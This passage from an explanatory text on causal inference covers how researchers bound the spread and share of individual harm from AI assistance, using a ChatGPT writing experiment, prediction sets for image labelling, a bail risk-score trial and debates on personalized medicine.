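|σ1 − σ0| ≤ standard deviation of individual effects ≤ σ1 + σ0

Suppose the standard deviation of scores is 1.0 without AI and 0.7 with it. The standard deviation of individual effects is then between 0.3 and 1.7. If each person's scores with and without AI were unrelated, the standard deviation of the effects would be √(1.0² + 0.7²), or 1.22.

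Unequal spreads prove that AI does not change everyone's score by the same amount, since adding the same number to every score would leave the spread unchanged. But effects can also differ between people when the spreads are equal. If AI made Gina and Kira swap scores and left everyone else's score unchanged, one would gain 40 points and the other would lose 40, but the spread would stay the same. When the standard deviation of scores is 1.0 both with and without AI, the standard deviation of the individual effects can be anywhere from 0 to 2.0.

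A narrower spread also shows that people who would score low without AI tend to gain more. A person's score with AI is their score without it plus the individual effect. If effects were unrelated to unaided scores, they would widen the spread or leave it unchanged, so a narrower spread requires larger effects, on average, where unaided scores are lower. But unaided scores include luck. In *Testing for Rank Invariance or Similarity in Program Evaluation*, Dong and Shen (2015) imagine students and their exact clones taking the same test. Their scores differ by chance, and the clones of unlucky students usually do better than the students themselves, so low scorers would tend to show larger gains even if a treatment did nothing.

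Researchers can often tighten the limits by using the full distributions of scores. Pairing the two groups' scores in the same rank order gives the smallest possible variance of effects, and pairing them in reverse order gives the largest. As in the inventory game, though, chance alone can make the estimated minimum positive. To see how much apparent variation to expect from chance, Djebbari and Smith repeatedly drew both a pretend treatment group and a pretend control group from their real control group.

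### Did the writers' grades become less spread out?

In the working paper, Noy and Zhang wrote that ChatGPT "compresses the productivity distribution", but their main evidence is the difference between the slopes. A flatter slope means that first grades matter less for second grades. The overall spread of second grades can stay the same if other things, such as luck, matter more.

The standard error of a slope depends on how widely grades scatter around the line, so the scatter can be roughly estimated from the published standard errors (0.053 and 0.065). It is about 1.07 points in the control group and 1.23 in the ChatGPT group. Adding the part of the spread that first grades predict gives overall standard deviations for the second grades of about 1.26 and 1.27. By this calculation, ChatGPT closed about half the gap between people who had started with high and low grades, but second grades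 were as spread out as they would have been without it. The calculation assumes that grades scatter about equally along the whole line, so the spread may have narrowed or widened slightly.

With nearly equal spreads, the formula above allows the standard deviation of individual effects to be anywhere from about zero to 2.5 points. Knowing people's first grades narrows this range. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (Ji, Lei and Spector, 2026) gives the sharp minimum for the variance when researchers also know people's traits. This minimum is the variance of the average effects across groups of people with the same traits, plus the average of the smallest variance possible within each group.

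For the writers, the group-average effect falls by 0.243 points for each point of first grade, and first grades have a standard deviation of about 1.33. The first part of the variance is therefore (0.243 × 1.33)², or about 0.10. The second part is roughly the squared difference between the two scatters, (1.23 − 1.07)², or about 0.02. The standard deviation of individual effects is then at least 0.36 points, compared with an average effect of about 0.6. This minimum would be about half as large if the true difference between the slopes were at the low end of its confidence interval. The same approach lowers the maximum only slightly, to about 2.3 points.

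### Choosing how closely the two outcomes are related

When the limits are this wide, researchers have to choose what to assume. Economists faced this choice with a large experiment on job training under the US Job Training Partnership Act. *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* (Clements, Heckman and Smith, 1994) examines how the estimated distribution of individual effects depends on how closely people's outcomes with and without training are assumed to be related.

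The example with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.7 shows how much depends on this. Suppose the average gain is 0.5 and the two scores jointly follow a bell curve:

| Assumed correlation between a person's two scores | Standard deviation of individual effects | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ranks preserved) | 0.30 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 29% |
| 0 (unrelated) | 1.22 | 34% |
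| −1 (ranks reversed) | 1.70 | 38% |

All five rows fit the same experimental data. Lowering the correlation from 1 to 0.9 triples the share harmed.

For the training program, Clements and colleagues had to assume a strong positive relationship between people's outcomes with and without the program to get plausible results. The published version, *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments* (Heckman, Smith and Clements, 1997), reports that differences in response are large enough to matter and that the classical limits, which assume nothing about the relationship, are not very informative. According to Dong and Shen, the 1997 paper also found exact rank preservation implausible. The remaining option is to assume a close but imperfect relationship, which is reasonable for many programs but still allows a wide range of answers.

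Another option is to assume that a person's gain is unrelated to their unaided score, which makes the variance of effects exactly σ1² − σ0². Djebbari and Smith tried this for the cash-transfer program, but the assumption cannot hold when AI narrows the spread of scores. Standard deviations of 1.0 without AI and 0.7 with it would give a variance of −0.51, and a variance cannot be negative.

The Roy model assumes that each person picks whichever option gives them the better outcome, so their choices also give information about how the two outcomes are related. Abbring and Heckman (2013), in *Econometric Evaluation of Social Programs Part III*, describe it as a special case in which the joint distribution can be recovered. The model does not suit the writing experiment well. Most participants had never used ChatGPT and could hardly have known how it would affect their grades. People with low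 first grades gained more on average, but they were no more likely to use it. Many may have chosen it mainly to save time.

### Testing whether ranks are preserved

Economists still rely on assumptions about ranks. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026), in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, use one to estimate how a scholarship for top scorers in Malawi changed students' later results through their motivation. Even an ideal experiment would not identify this effect without further assumptions. They also give bounds on the effect under weaker assumptions.

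A between-person experiment can't directly show whether people would keep the same rank with AI, but researchers can test one consequence of rank preservation. If everyone keeps their rank, people with any given trait must be as likely to be in the top quarter with AI as without it. For example, if 30% of graduates would be in the top quarter without AI, 30% must be there with it. Researchers can estimate both percentages because each group contains graduates.

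Dong and Shen built a formal test on this idea. The test also covers a weaker assumption called rank similarity, which allows for luck. A person's rank may differ between conditions, as with the students and their clones, but their chance of landing at each rank must be the same in both. Under rank similarity, quantile effects no longer give each person's exact effect, but averaging them still gives the effect a person should expect.

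When Dong and Shen applied the test to the job-training data, they rejected rank similarity for both men and women. Men changed places throughout the earnings distribution, and women mainly near the bottom. As a check, they repeated the test with age as the outcome, which training cannot change, and found no violation. Failing the test is evidence against rank preservation, but passing it does not establish rank preservation, because people with the same measured traits could change places among themselves without affecting the result. Counting those moves requires observing the same people under both conditions, for example by having them answer alone and then with a chatbot.

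The writing experiment offers a rough version of the test, with first grades as the trait. If ChatGPT had preserved ranks and pulled everyone's grade halfway toward the average, the slope and the spread would both have halved, and first grades would have predicted people's ranks just as well as before. Based on the estimated spreads, the correlation between first and second grades was about 0.52 in the control group and 0.26 in the ChatGPT group. In groups of this size, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in a thousand experiments. ChatGPT therefore probably changed people's ranks, as you would expect if many of them were handing in its text almost unchanged.

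## Who is harmed when software narrows the choices in image labelling

Suppose an AI system shows people a short list of possible answers and they must choose one. Whenever the right answer is not on the list, everyone who uses the tool gets the question wrong, so a researcher knows the result with AI without observing it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) uses this fact to estimate how often such a tool does harm, meaning that a person answers wrongly with the list but would have been right without it. The method needs only the answers people give on their own, but to get an exact figure it must assume that a list containing the right answer never misleads anyone.

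### How the tool makes its list

The task is to say which of 16 things, such as a bear, a bottle or a truck, appears in a photo with added noise. An image classifier, a program trained to recognize objects, gives each of the 16 labels a score between 0 and 1. The tool always lists the highest-scoring label, along with every other label that scores at least 1 − λ, where the designer sets λ (lambda) anywhere from 0 to 1.

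Suppose the classifier gives "truck" 0.55, "car" 0.30 and "boat" 0.10, and the other 13 labels share the remaining 0.05. With λ at 0.6, a label needs a score of at least 0.4, so the list contains only "truck". Raising λ to 0.8 adds "car", and raising it to 0.95 adds "boat". At λ = 0 the person always gets a single label, and at λ = 1 the list contains all 16, which is the same as working alone. A higher λ makes the list less likely to omit the true label, but it leaves people with a harder choice.

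An earlier experiment, in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), compared this strict tool with a lenient one that also offered the option "Other". People were consistently more accurate with the strict tool. The method for estimating harm also depends on the tool being strict, because a person who can choose "Other" might be right even when the true label is not on the list.

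### From unaided answers to the share harmed

When someone has identified a photo without the tool, the researchers can still run the classifier to find out which list of labels the tool would have shown. They also know the true label. If it is not on the list, the person would have been wrong with the tool, so the tool would have harmed anyone who was right without it. People who were wrong without it would have been wrong either way.

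If the true label is on the list, the result with the tool is still unknown. Here the researchers assume counterfactual monotonicity: a person who picks the true label from a longer list would also have picked it from any shorter list that contains it. Working alone amounts to choosing from the full list of 16. Anyone who was right alone would therefore also be right with a shorter list that includes the true label, which rules out harm in these cases. This leaves:

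share harmed = share of answers that are right alone and have the true label missing from the list

Here is an invented set of 100 unaided answers:

| | True label on the list | True label missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 74 | 3 | 77 |
| Wrong alone | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The share harmed is 3%. Multiplying the 77% accuracy by the 5% of lists that omit the true label gives 3.9%, which is too high because the photos this classifier gets wrong are also harder for people.

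If an experiment then finds that people are right 88% of the time with the list, the share helped can also be calculated. The average gain of 11 points equals the share helped minus the 3% harmed, so the tool helps in 14% of cases. The method also identifies the three answers that the tool would have spoiled, but not which 14 of the 21 in the bottom left cell the tool would have corrected.

### Two versions of monotonicity

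Counterfactual monotonicity compares what one person would do with two different lists for the same photo at the same moment, so no experiment can show both. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez based the assumption on research in psychology and marketing suggesting that more options make a decision harder. That is plausible as a general tendency, but the assumption allows no exceptions. A short list also shows people which labels the classifier rated as likely. Someone who would have answered "truck" without hesitation might doubt it when the only alternative is "car".

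There is some indirect evidence for the assumption. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez wrote algorithms that search for the most accurate value of λ, and the versions that relied on counterfactual monotonicity spent fewer trials on poor values. But these versions got only gradually worse as violations became more common. They could therefore perform well even if a modest number of people were misled, which matters a great deal when the estimated harm is only a few percent.

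A weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, is about success rates rather than individuals. It requires that, for any given photo, people are at least as likely to pick the true label from a shorter list that contains it as from a longer one. An experiment can test this by measuring the two rates in different people.

The 2023 experiment provided the data for such a test. 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photos, covering every list that the tool could produce for each photo. Each combination of photo and list received only about ten answers, too few to test single photos, so Straitouri and colleagues grouped photos by true label and difficulty, and people by skill. People were more accurate with shorter lists as long as the photos were not too easy. This supports the assumption for groups of photos, although the assumption is about every photo.

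Passing the test does not establish the stronger assumption. If 80% of people are right with all 16 labels and 90% are right with a short list, up to 10% could still be people who would be right with all 16 but are wrong with the short list.

The weaker assumption alone gives a range for the share harmed, not an exact figure. The lower limit is the share of cases where the person is right alone and the list omits the true label. The upper limit adds the share where the person is wrong alone and the list contains the true label. This is because anyone harmed by a list that contains the true label must be wrong with it, and the assumption implies that no more people are wrong with such a list than without it. In the example, the share harmed is between 3% and 3% + 21% = 24%.

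Straitouri and colleagues report that the gap between the lower and upper limits on harm is often large. The upper limit can be very loose. When λ = 1, the list excludes nothing and can do no harm, yet the upper limit equals the share of people who are wrong when working alone, which is about 23% for the noisiest photos in their analysis.

### The trade-off between accuracy and harm

A designer may want to keep harm below some limit, such as 1% of answers. Straitouri and colleagues set aside a sample of *n* unaided answers, count the number *k* that each value of λ would spoil, and choose the smallest λ for which:

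(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the limit

The extra 1 in each part allows for the next answer, which the researchers have not yet seen. With a limit of 1%, the tool may spoil only one answer out of 200 (0.5%), but nine out of 1,000 (0.9%). A small sample therefore leads to longer lists than necessary, and the researchers found that larger samples made their choices less cautious. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the method keeps average harm within the limit.

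The test used 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people and left out the noisiest photos, on which people did badly. On the hardest photos that remained, people alone were right 77.1% of the time and the best of five classifiers was right 84.6% of the time. Every value of λ below 1 did some harm. There was also a trade-off between accuracy and harm, since the most accurate lists did not meet the 1% limit. This trade-off was minimal on easier photos, where people alone were right 86% or 90% of the time.

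These answers came from people working alone, so the researchers had to predict how accurate people would be with the lists, using a statistical model of how people choose. The same trade-off appeared in the larger dataset, which contains real answers given with lists.

The finding that some harm always occurs holds even without monotonicity, because a person who was right alone is certain to be wrong when the true label is missing from the list. But the measured amount of harm assumes monotonicity. If lists sometimes mislead people even when they contain the true label, the real figure is higher, and a tool that seems to meet the 1% limit may exceed it. The study also counts all mistakes as equally bad and uses a single collection of photos. People disagree about whether designers should give up accuracy to avoid harming individuals.

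Another way to avoid the assumption is to ask people for their own answers first. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) combines a person's list of possible answers with an AI's. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a conversation in which the two take turns proposing lists. In its simplest form, its definition counts harm whenever the person's list contains the true answer and the AI's reply leaves it out, which researchers can observe directly once they know the true answer. The method adjusts the AI's lists as results come in, and it kept harm close to the chosen rate in simulated medical diagnoses and in a picture-reasoning experiment with people. However, the definition doesn't measure harm to the final decision, because a person may stick with a right answer that the AI has dropped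 or abandon one that it has kept.

### Limits from measured traits

Researchers who have tested a tool on people can narrow the limits without assuming monotonicity. Write X for the traits that they have measured, μ0(X) for the success rate without AI among people who share those traits, and μ1(X) for the success rate with AI. Kallus proved that the sharp limits are:

mean of max(0, μ0(X) − μ1(X)) ≤ share harmed ≤ mean of min(μ0(X), 1 − μ1(X))

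The formula applies the limits from the two-by-two table to each group and then averages the results over the population.

A trait can also belong to the task. Whether the list contains the true label depends only on the photo and λ, so it is the same whether or not the person uses the tool. In the example, this splits the 100 answers into 95 and 5. Among the five, nobody can be right with the list, so the tool harms exactly the three who were right alone. Among the 95, people are right 74 times alone and 88 times with the list. Only seven are wrong with it, so between zero and seven are harmed. The share harmed is therefore between 3% and 10%, and the calculation requires neither kind of monotonicity:

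| What the researcher uses | Share harmed |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy with and without the list | 0 to 12% |
| The same, split by whether the true label is on the list | 3% to 10% |
| Unaided answers and interventional monotonicity | 3% to 24% |
| Unaided answers and counterfactual monotonicity | 3% |

The third row has the widest range because it uses no data on how people perform with the tool. Interventional monotonicity is therefore most useful for predicting harm before anyone has tried a tool. After an experiment like the one with 2,751 people, the second row gives a better answer with fewer assumptions.

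Traits of people work in the same way. Suppose that 60% of users are specialists, who do worse with a tool, and the rest are generalists, who do better:

| | Right alone | Right with the tool | Lowest share harmed | Highest share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists (60% of users) | 90% | 75% | 15% | 25% |
| Generalists (40% of users) | 40% | 80% | 0 | 20% |
| Everyone, using the groups | 70% | 77% | 9% | 23% |
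| Everyone, ignoring the groups | 70% | 77% | 0 | 23% |

The lower limit for everyone is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 0 = 9%. As with the experienced workers and novices, it rises above zero because the two groups' average effects have opposite signs, but here the upper limit does not change.

Kallus found such a case in a French experiment on help for unemployed people. Replacing privately run job counseling with public counseling would slightly raise the share of people who find work within six months. If the analysis ignores people's traits, the data are compatible with nobody being harmed. When it includes them, the lower limit on the share of people harmed is above zero even after allowing for chance, so the change must leave some people without a job they would otherwise have found. The formula does not identify these people, but Kallus suggests looking first in the groups whose average effect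 is negative.

For graded results, researchers can apply the largest-gap formula from the inventory game to each group before averaging. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, show that this never gives wider limits than pooling everyone's scores first. They also separate direct harm from indirect harm. A drug, for example, may act on a disease directly and affect health indirectly through its side effects. In one of their examples, the direct effect harms half the people and the indirect effect harms the other half, but nobody is worse off overall because the other effect makes up for each person's loss.

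### Four groups are enough

When researchers have measured many traits, hardly any two people share all of them. The success rates μ0(X) and μ1(X) must then come from a statistical model, whose errors can distort the limits. The lower limit adds up the cases where AI appears to do harm and counts all the others as zero. Random errors that exaggerate harm therefore raise the total, while errors in the other direction often have no effect.

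Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, show how serious errors in a model's estimates can be. One of their simulations had 500 people and a true share harmed of 0.1%. Putting one model's estimates straight into the formula gave average lower and upper limits of 2.5% and 11.7%, and the range excluded the true share in all 1,000 repetitions. Kallus's estimation method includes a correction for such errors.

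Liang and Wu take a simpler approach, based on a proof that at most four groups are needed to reach the sharp limits. Two questions define the groups:

- **Is success more likely with the treatment or without it?** Separating people by the answer gives the best lower limit.
- **Do the two success rates add up to more than 100%?** Separating people by the answer gives the best upper limit, because it determines whether μ0 or 1 − μ1 is smaller.

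The upper limit stayed at 23% in the last example because the two rates add up to more than 100% in both groups, 165% for specialists and 120% for generalists. In the earlier example of experienced workers and novices, the sums were 150% and 70%, on opposite sides of 100%, so the upper limit fell from 40% to 25%.

Liang and Wu form the groups by training a model on half of the data and using it to sort the people in the other half. They then compare the actual success rates within each group, swap the two halves and average the results. If the model sorts people badly, the limits are wider than necessary but still valid, because treatment is still random within each group.

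One application of the method used an HIV trial that compared a combination of two drugs with one drug alone. Success meant a higher count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, after about 20 weeks. The combination raised the success rate by 11.9 percentage points. Without using patients' traits, the method could only place the share of patients harmed by the combination between 0 and 43.6%. Using traits, one version of the method narrowed that range to between 0.4% and 31.8%. The 0.4% could easily be due to chance, so the combination may have harmed no one or as many as nearly a third of patients.

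### Assuming that the two outcomes are related

If measured traits leave the limits too wide, researchers may be tempted to add an assumption about how a person's two outcomes are related. In *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence*, Mandel and Rodan (2026) examine one such assumption using a trial with 500 stroke patients. Some received usual care plus a treatment delivered through an artery, and the rest received usual care alone. After 90 days, doctors rated each patient's condition, which Mandel and Rodan put on a six-level scale from death (level 1) to no significant disability (level 6).

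In the stroke trial, 51.1% of the treated patients and 35.6% of the others were at level 4 or better. This difference of 15.5 points is the largest at any level, so at least 15.5% of patients must have benefited, and at most 79.0%. In 2018 the statisticians Lu, Ding and Dasgupta suggested a higher minimum for cases where the two outcomes are positively related, which is the share who would benefit if the outcomes were unrelated. This raises the trial's minimum from 15.5% to 48.6%.

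Mandel and Rodan show that a positive relationship does not justify this step. Suppose a treatment has no effect on anyone and patients are spread equally over three outcome levels. Each patient's outcomes with and without treatment are then identical, so the relationship is as positive as it can be. But if the two outcomes were unrelated, the outcome with treatment would be better in three of the nine equally likely combinations. The method would therefore wrongly conclude that at least a third of patients benefit.

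The 48.6% is valid under a different condition, which Mandel and Rodan call diagonal tail dominance. It requires that, at every outcome level, patients who would end up at that level under usual care are at least as likely as patients in general to do better than that level with the treatment. At the lowest level, this means that patients who would die under usual care are at least as likely as the average patient to survive with the treatment. That is hard to believe, since they are presumably the most seriously ill.

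The condition is more plausible at the upper levels, where patients who would do well under usual care would probably also do well with the treatment. Mandel and Rodan consider it safer to assume the condition only for level 4 and above, which raises the minimum from 15.5% to 22.4%. No trial can test either version of the condition.

For answers that are either right or wrong, the full condition would require people who are wrong alone to be at least as likely as others to be right with the tool. That contradicts the usual view that skill helps both with and without the tool. The opposite assumption, the positive correlation that Wu and colleagues considered, is more believable, and it lowers the maximum harm instead of raising the minimum benefit. Under this assumption, the tool can harm at most 74 × 7/95, or about 5.5, of the 95 image answers with the true label on the list, so the upper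 limit on total harm falls from 10% to 8.5%.

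## Comparing a judge's error rates with and without a risk score

Researchers could check answers in the image-labelling task against an answer key, but bail decisions have no such key, because a judge who jails someone also prevents the conduct that would show whether jail was necessary. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) studied a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge set bail with or without a computed risk score. They could not measure the judge's error rate, but they could measure how much the score changed it.

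### The trial and its two gaps

At an arrested person's first court appearance, the judge can release them on a signed promise to return or demand cash bail, a deposit they must pay to go free. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, comes from a fixed formula that uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. It rates the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime, each on a six-level scale, and it flags a high risk of violent crime. Another formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of release or bail. The tool is far simpler than a chatbot, but the same method would work for any system that gives a yes-or-no recommendation.

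The judge saw the score in a random set of cases. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, 948 with the score and 943 without. Shin warns in *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that these interim data include only half of the trial's cases and half of the follow-up period, and that the researchers use them to illustrate methods, not to draw conclusions about the score.

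Two facts are missing from the records. The judge decided each case once, so nobody knows what the decision would have been in the other condition. And when the judge demanded bail, nobody knows what the person would have done if released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. (Some people pay the bail and go free, so bail does not always mean jail.) There are four possible combinations:

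| | Would not commit a new crime if released | Would commit a new crime if released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | Correct release | Wrongful release |
| Judge demands bail | Needless bail | Justified bail |

Researchers can count the cases in each cell of the top row by observing what released people do, but they know only the total for the bottom row.

### How the unknown number cancels

Suppose that a trial gives these results, in numbers of cases per 100:

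| | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct releases | 55 | 58 | +3 |
| Wrongful releases | 20 | 18 | −2 |
| Bail, needless or justified | 25 | 24 | −1 |

Let N be the number of people per 100 who would not commit a new crime if released. N is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of these N people gets either a correct release or needless bail, so the number of needless bail decisions is N − 55 without the score and N − 58 with it. The score therefore reduces needless bail decisions by 3, whatever N is. Wrongful releases also fell by 2, so the score prevents 5 errors per 100 cases.

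In this example, N could be anywhere from 58 to 80. Two possible values give very different error rates but the same change:

| | N = 60, without score | N = 60, with score | N = 80, without score | N = 80, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful releases | 20 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| Needless bail | 5 | 2 | 25 | 22 |
| All errors | 25 | 20 | 45 | 40 |

The general rule is:

change in errors = change in wrongful releases − change in correct releases

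One line of the published article has the wrong sign for the change in needless bail, but the theorem after it is correct. People who consider needless bail more or less serious than a wrongful release can weight the last term accordingly. The relative improvement remains unknown, because five fewer errors could be a fifth of the total or a ninth.

### The score may act only through the bail decision

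The cancellation works only if the score affects people's conduct solely through the judge's choice between release and bail. It would fail if the judge told people their scores and this changed how they behaved. An earlier version of the paper (2024) mentions that the score could also affect conduct through monitoring, drug tests or stay-away orders, which the judge can impose but the analysis leaves out.

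Suppose that seeing the score leads the judge to monitor more of the people released but doesn't change who is released, and that the extra monitoring stops three people per 100 from committing a crime. Wrongful releases then fall by three per 100 and correct releases rise by three. The formula would give six fewer bail errors per 100, even though the bail decisions were the same.

The analysis also assumes that scores in earlier cases do not affect later decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues included only first arrests to make this assumption more plausible. A judge who sees the score in half of all cases could still learn to weigh the facts it uses when deciding the other half, which would make decisions in the two groups more alike.

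### Results for the judge

Shin gives the estimated changes and their standard errors, from which the 95% confidence intervals below follow:

| Share of all cases | Change when the judge saw the score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful releases | +1.8 points | −1.8 to +5.4 |
| Needless bail | +2.4 points | −1.9 to +6.7 |
| All errors | +4.2 points | −2.8 to +11.2 |

Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. They also describe the error rate as unchanged and the estimates as relatively precise. Both descriptions are too strong, because the data are compatible with anything from almost three fewer errors per 100 cases to 11 more.

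Seeing the score shifted the judge's decisions toward the formula's recommendations. When the formula recommended release, the share of cases in which the judge demanded bail fell from 14.9% without the score to 11.4% with it. When the formula recommended bail, the share rose from 43.3% to 51.6%. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate was 25.2% without the score and 25.6% with it. By these figures, the score changed at least one decision in twenty. It may have changed many more, because within each set of cases some decisions could have become harsher while others became more lenient.

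The researchers also looked for when the judge should see the score. The best simple rule they found shows the score only for people with several high ratings. This would lower the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

### Why the score alone can only be bounded

No group in the trial had its bail decisions made by the formula alone. The formula does give a recommendation for every case, though, so the researchers could compare its recommendations with the judge's decisions. In the group without the score, the numbers of cases were:

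| | Formula recommends release | Formula recommends bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 510 | 195 |
| Judge demands bail | 89 | 149 |

When the judge and the formula agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases cancel out. In the 195 cases where only the formula favors bail, the judge released the person, so the outcome is known. The judge required bail for the 89 people whom only the formula would have released, so we don't know whether they would have committed a crime if released. If all of them would have, the formula would have made 89 wrongful releases, and if none would have, the judge made 89 needless bail decisions.

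These 89 people are 9.4% of the group, so the range for each type of error is up to 9.4 points wide. Randomization helps to narrow it. When the judge saw the score, only 7.4% of cases had bail against a recommendation of release, so fewer outcomes were hidden. Because the two groups are alike, what released people did in one group also limits what the hidden outcomes in the other could be. Using both groups and people's measured traits, the researchers reduced the width to 6.0 points:

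| Formula alone compared with | Wrongful releases | Needless bail | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the score | −4.0 to +2.0 points | +6.7 to +12.7 points | +2.7 to +14.7 points |
| Judge with the score | −5.8 to +0.2 points | +4.2 to +10.2 points | −1.6 to +10.4 points |

These ranges do not account for sampling error. With that error included, the formula alone still produced significantly more needless bail than the judge alone. This is unsurprising, since the formula recommends bail in 36% of cases and the judge demands it in about 25%. The difference in total errors was significant for non-white arrestees but not for arrestees as a whole, so the evidence that the formula is less accurate overall is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

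The judge alone is clearly preferable to the formula if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. The researchers also asked Llama 3, an older language model, to decide the same cases from the same facts, and it too produced more needless bail than the judge.

### Do decisions need the missing pairing?

The estimated 4.2-percentage-point rise in the error rate is the share of cases in which the score turned a correct decision into a wrong one, minus the share in which it turned a wrong decision into a correct one. The trial identifies this difference but not either share. The difference is enough for a county that only wants fewer errors, but someone who thinks it especially bad for software to make a correct decision wrong would want to know both shares.

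Ben-Michael and colleagues define an error by what a person would do if released, which avoids a similar pairing with what that person would do under bail. They count bail as justified if the person would commit a crime after release, even if that person would pay the bail and commit the crime anyway. An earlier analysis of the trial separated such "risky" cases from "preventable" ones, in which bail stops the crime. That distinction depends on how each person would behave under both decisions, so it requires stronger assumptions.

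Statisticians disagree about whether such pairings should guide decisions. *Personalized decision making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2023) argues that they should, using a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease as its main example. In a randomized trial, 49% of both men and women survive with the drug and 21% without it. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose to take it. Among men, the survival rate is 70% both for those who take the drug and for those who don't. Among women, it is 27% for those who take it and 70% for those who don't.

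Together, these numbers reveal what the trial alone could not. Of every 100 men, 70 choose the drug and 49 of them survive. The trial shows that if all 100 took it, only 49 would survive, so none of the 30 who avoid it would have survived with it. Yet 21 of those 30 survive without it, so the drug would have killed them. The same subtraction fills in the rest of the table:

| Patients, per 100 of each sex | Survive with the drug | Survive without it | Saved by the drug | Killed by the drug |
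|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who choose it (70) | 49 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Men who avoid it (30) | 0 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Women who choose it (70) | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Women who avoid it (30) | 30 | 21 | 9 | 0 |

The drug saves 28% of women and kills none, but it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take it without hesitation, while a man has a difficult choice.

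Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, reply that expected outcomes are enough. If a doctor knows which men would choose the drug, the survival rates in the table show that these men should get it and the others should not, and 70% of men then survive. If the doctor doesn't know, the best rule is to give the drug to every man, and 49% survive. On this view, the useful discovery is that patients' choices predict how they respond, which can guide treatment without any estimate of individual harm. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) shows more generally that, under Mueller and Pearl's own minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree on whether there is harm if both use the same information.

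Dawid and Senn also doubt that anyone could do this calculation with real data. The people in the trial and those outside it must be alike, including in how many would choose the drug. They cite an arthritis study with two nearly identical parts, in which patients given the same drug had different results. The calculation also gives exact answers only when the numbers are unusually convenient. In another of their examples, the trial results are the same and 70% of patients again choose the drug, but only 29% of those who take it and 33% of those who avoid it survive. The calculation then shows only that the drug saves between 28% and 40% of patients and kills between 0 and 12%.

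Even so, the share harmed is useful for deciding what to study next. If the drug killed no men, no way of choosing whom to treat could raise men's survival above 49%. Since it kills 21%, a test that identified those men in advance could raise survival to 70%. A hospital that knew only the average effect would not know whether to look for such a test.

### When causing harm counts for more

Dawid and Senn use the same invented men for their strongest objection. A doctor following the principle "first, do no harm" might count each death caused by the drug as three times as important as each life saved. The drug would kill 21% of the men and save 49%, but three times 21 is 63, so the doctor withholds it from every man and 21% survive instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it "difficult to see how this could be regarded as ethical". Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized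 medicine*, likewise warn that when the outcome is death, decisions based on individual harm will generally let more people die.

The arithmetic is correct, but it does not refute someone who believes that killing is worse than failing to save, because that person is not trying to maximize the number of survivors. Mueller and Pearl describe another drug, which relieves pain and leaves the death rate at 10%. It may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. A patient's chance of dying is the same in both cases, so taking the drug has the better expected outcome either way because it relieves pain. Mueller and Pearl think many patients would reasonably refuse it in the second case.

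Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, show exactly when this disagreement affects a decision. Let *g* be the value of helping one person and *l* the cost of harming one. If the treatment itself costs nothing, its value is:

*g* × share helped − *l* × share harmed = *g* × average effect − (*l* − *g*) × share harmed

If harming and helping count equally, the last term is zero and the average effect is enough to decide, as Dawid and Senn say. Otherwise, the decision also depends on the share harmed, for which a trial usually gives only bounds.

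Take the earlier example in which 50 people out of 100 succeed alone and 60 succeed with AI. The average effect is 10 points and the share harmed is between 0 and 40%. If harm counts double, with *g* = 1 and *l* = 2, the value of providing the AI is 10 minus the number harmed, or anywhere from +10 to −30. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang choose the option with the smallest possible loss compared with some benchmark, and the benchmark can change the answer:

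- **Never providing the AI.** Providing it could lose 30 points and withholding it loses nothing, so the rule is to withhold.
- **Always providing the AI.** Withholding it could lose 10 points and providing it loses nothing, so the rule is to provide.
- **The best choice for the true share harmed, if anyone knew it.** Providing the AI could be 30 points worse than this and withholding it only 10 points worse, so the rule is to withhold.

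All three rules require only the two success rates, because those rates determine the limits on harm. Someone must still choose the benchmark and decide how much worse it is to cause harm than to fail to help. When the researchers applied the method to right heart catheterization, an invasive diagnostic procedure, the rules for selecting patients varied substantially with both choices.

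## Software developers who do some tasks with AI and some without

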